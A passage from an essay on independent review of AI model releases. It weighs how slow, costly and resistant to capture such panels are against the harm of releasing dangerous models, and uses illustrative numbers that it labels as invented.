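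Weinberg recommends hiring technical staff, certifying the tools, and building public alternatives to commercial ones. Whoever funds these measures must not gain influence over the result. It would be safer to require by law that every developer above a certain size pay a fee, whatever the verdict, than to rely on a contract that the company can decline to renew.

Publishing the evidence is also difficult. When OpenAI tested Astra on real software, it withheld the names of the products because the flaws might still be unfixed. An independent panel would have to do the same, and the resident would have to accept some of its case on trust. The convener could reduce the problem by letting a few cleared outsiders, including some nominated by critics of the release, read the secret material and state publicly whether it supports the panel's reasons.

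### Slow safeguards and the cost of waiting

The most common objection is that this would take too long. An independent panel has to recruit members, hear proposals, write its reasons and wait for appeals, and meanwhile people go without a useful product. Ovadya and colleagues reply that democratic processes can be very slow but need not be, especially if somebody invests in better ones. They also note that companies can decide faster than governments can regulate, so a process inside or alongside a company might avoid some of the delay. This is a reasonable hope, but it does not show that the benefits of a given month of delay outweigh the harm.

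Some invented numbers show when the slower, independent review would be worth having. Suppose 100 models come up for release, 90 safe and 10 unsafe. The company panel releases all the safe models immediately, along with five unsafe ones. The independent panel releases all the safe models 30 days later, along with two unsafe ones. The independent review therefore loses 90 × 30 = 2,700 days of benefit from safe models and prevents three unsafe releases. It is worth having if one unsafe release does more harm than a safe model does good in 900 days. If the convener can cut the review to a week, that threshold falls to 210 days.

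A bad release of a model that helps people write emails probably isn't that harmful, so a month's review of every new version would be a waste. For a model that can break into well-protected systems, preventing a bad release may justify losing 900 days of ordinary benefit. The objection is therefore a good reason to reserve full panels for the most dangerous models, but not to abolish them.

Staged release further reduces the harm caused by delay. If hospitals and vetted security staff can use a model while the panel is still deliberating, much of the benefit arrives on time. OpenAI's handling of Astra suggests that this is practical, although the company chose the early users itself.

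A related objection is that waiting is also a decision. Suppose the new model's medical advice would prevent two deaths a day. A panel that adjourns for a month because it wants more evidence accepts about 60 deaths to avoid the extra frauds. The panel may easily overlook these deaths, because fraud victims know they were harmed and can complain publicly, while nobody can tell which patients the model would have saved.

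This is a strong objection to any procedure that treats the present situation as harmless. It suggests that a panel that refuses or postpones a release should publish its reasons, as a panel that approves one does, and that a patient waiting for better advice should have the same right of appeal as the resident. Pettit's argument also supports this, because anyone who can block a treatment at will has power over the patients who need it.

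The convener also has to decide what happens if the panel reaches no decision in time. The company can exploit a default of release by overwhelming the panel with documents, and opponents can exploit a default of refusal by filing repeated appeals, which a competitor could pay them to do. A better default might be a small trial, with a fixed number of users and an end date. The company would have a reason to cooperate, because it wants more than a trial, and opponents would gain little from delay once the trial had begun.

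Competition is harder to deal with. If one company waits for a panel while its rivals launch, the public still faces the risk, possibly from a less careful developer. Reporter.gr quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who wants policies that apply to the whole industry rather than to one company. The argument is sound, although OpenAI has an obvious interest in it, because a voluntary panel would mostly delay the conscientious companies that chose to use it. Making the others wait would require a law, and one country's law would solve only part of the problem.

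Speed matters most when a released model is already causing harm, such as emptying bank accounts. Suspending it should not have to wait for twelve people to read a debate. The convener could be allowed to suspend a model at once on limited evidence, provided that it gives the company a full hearing within a week and lifts the suspension if the evidence does not hold up. If the convener was wrong, the company would lose a week's revenue.
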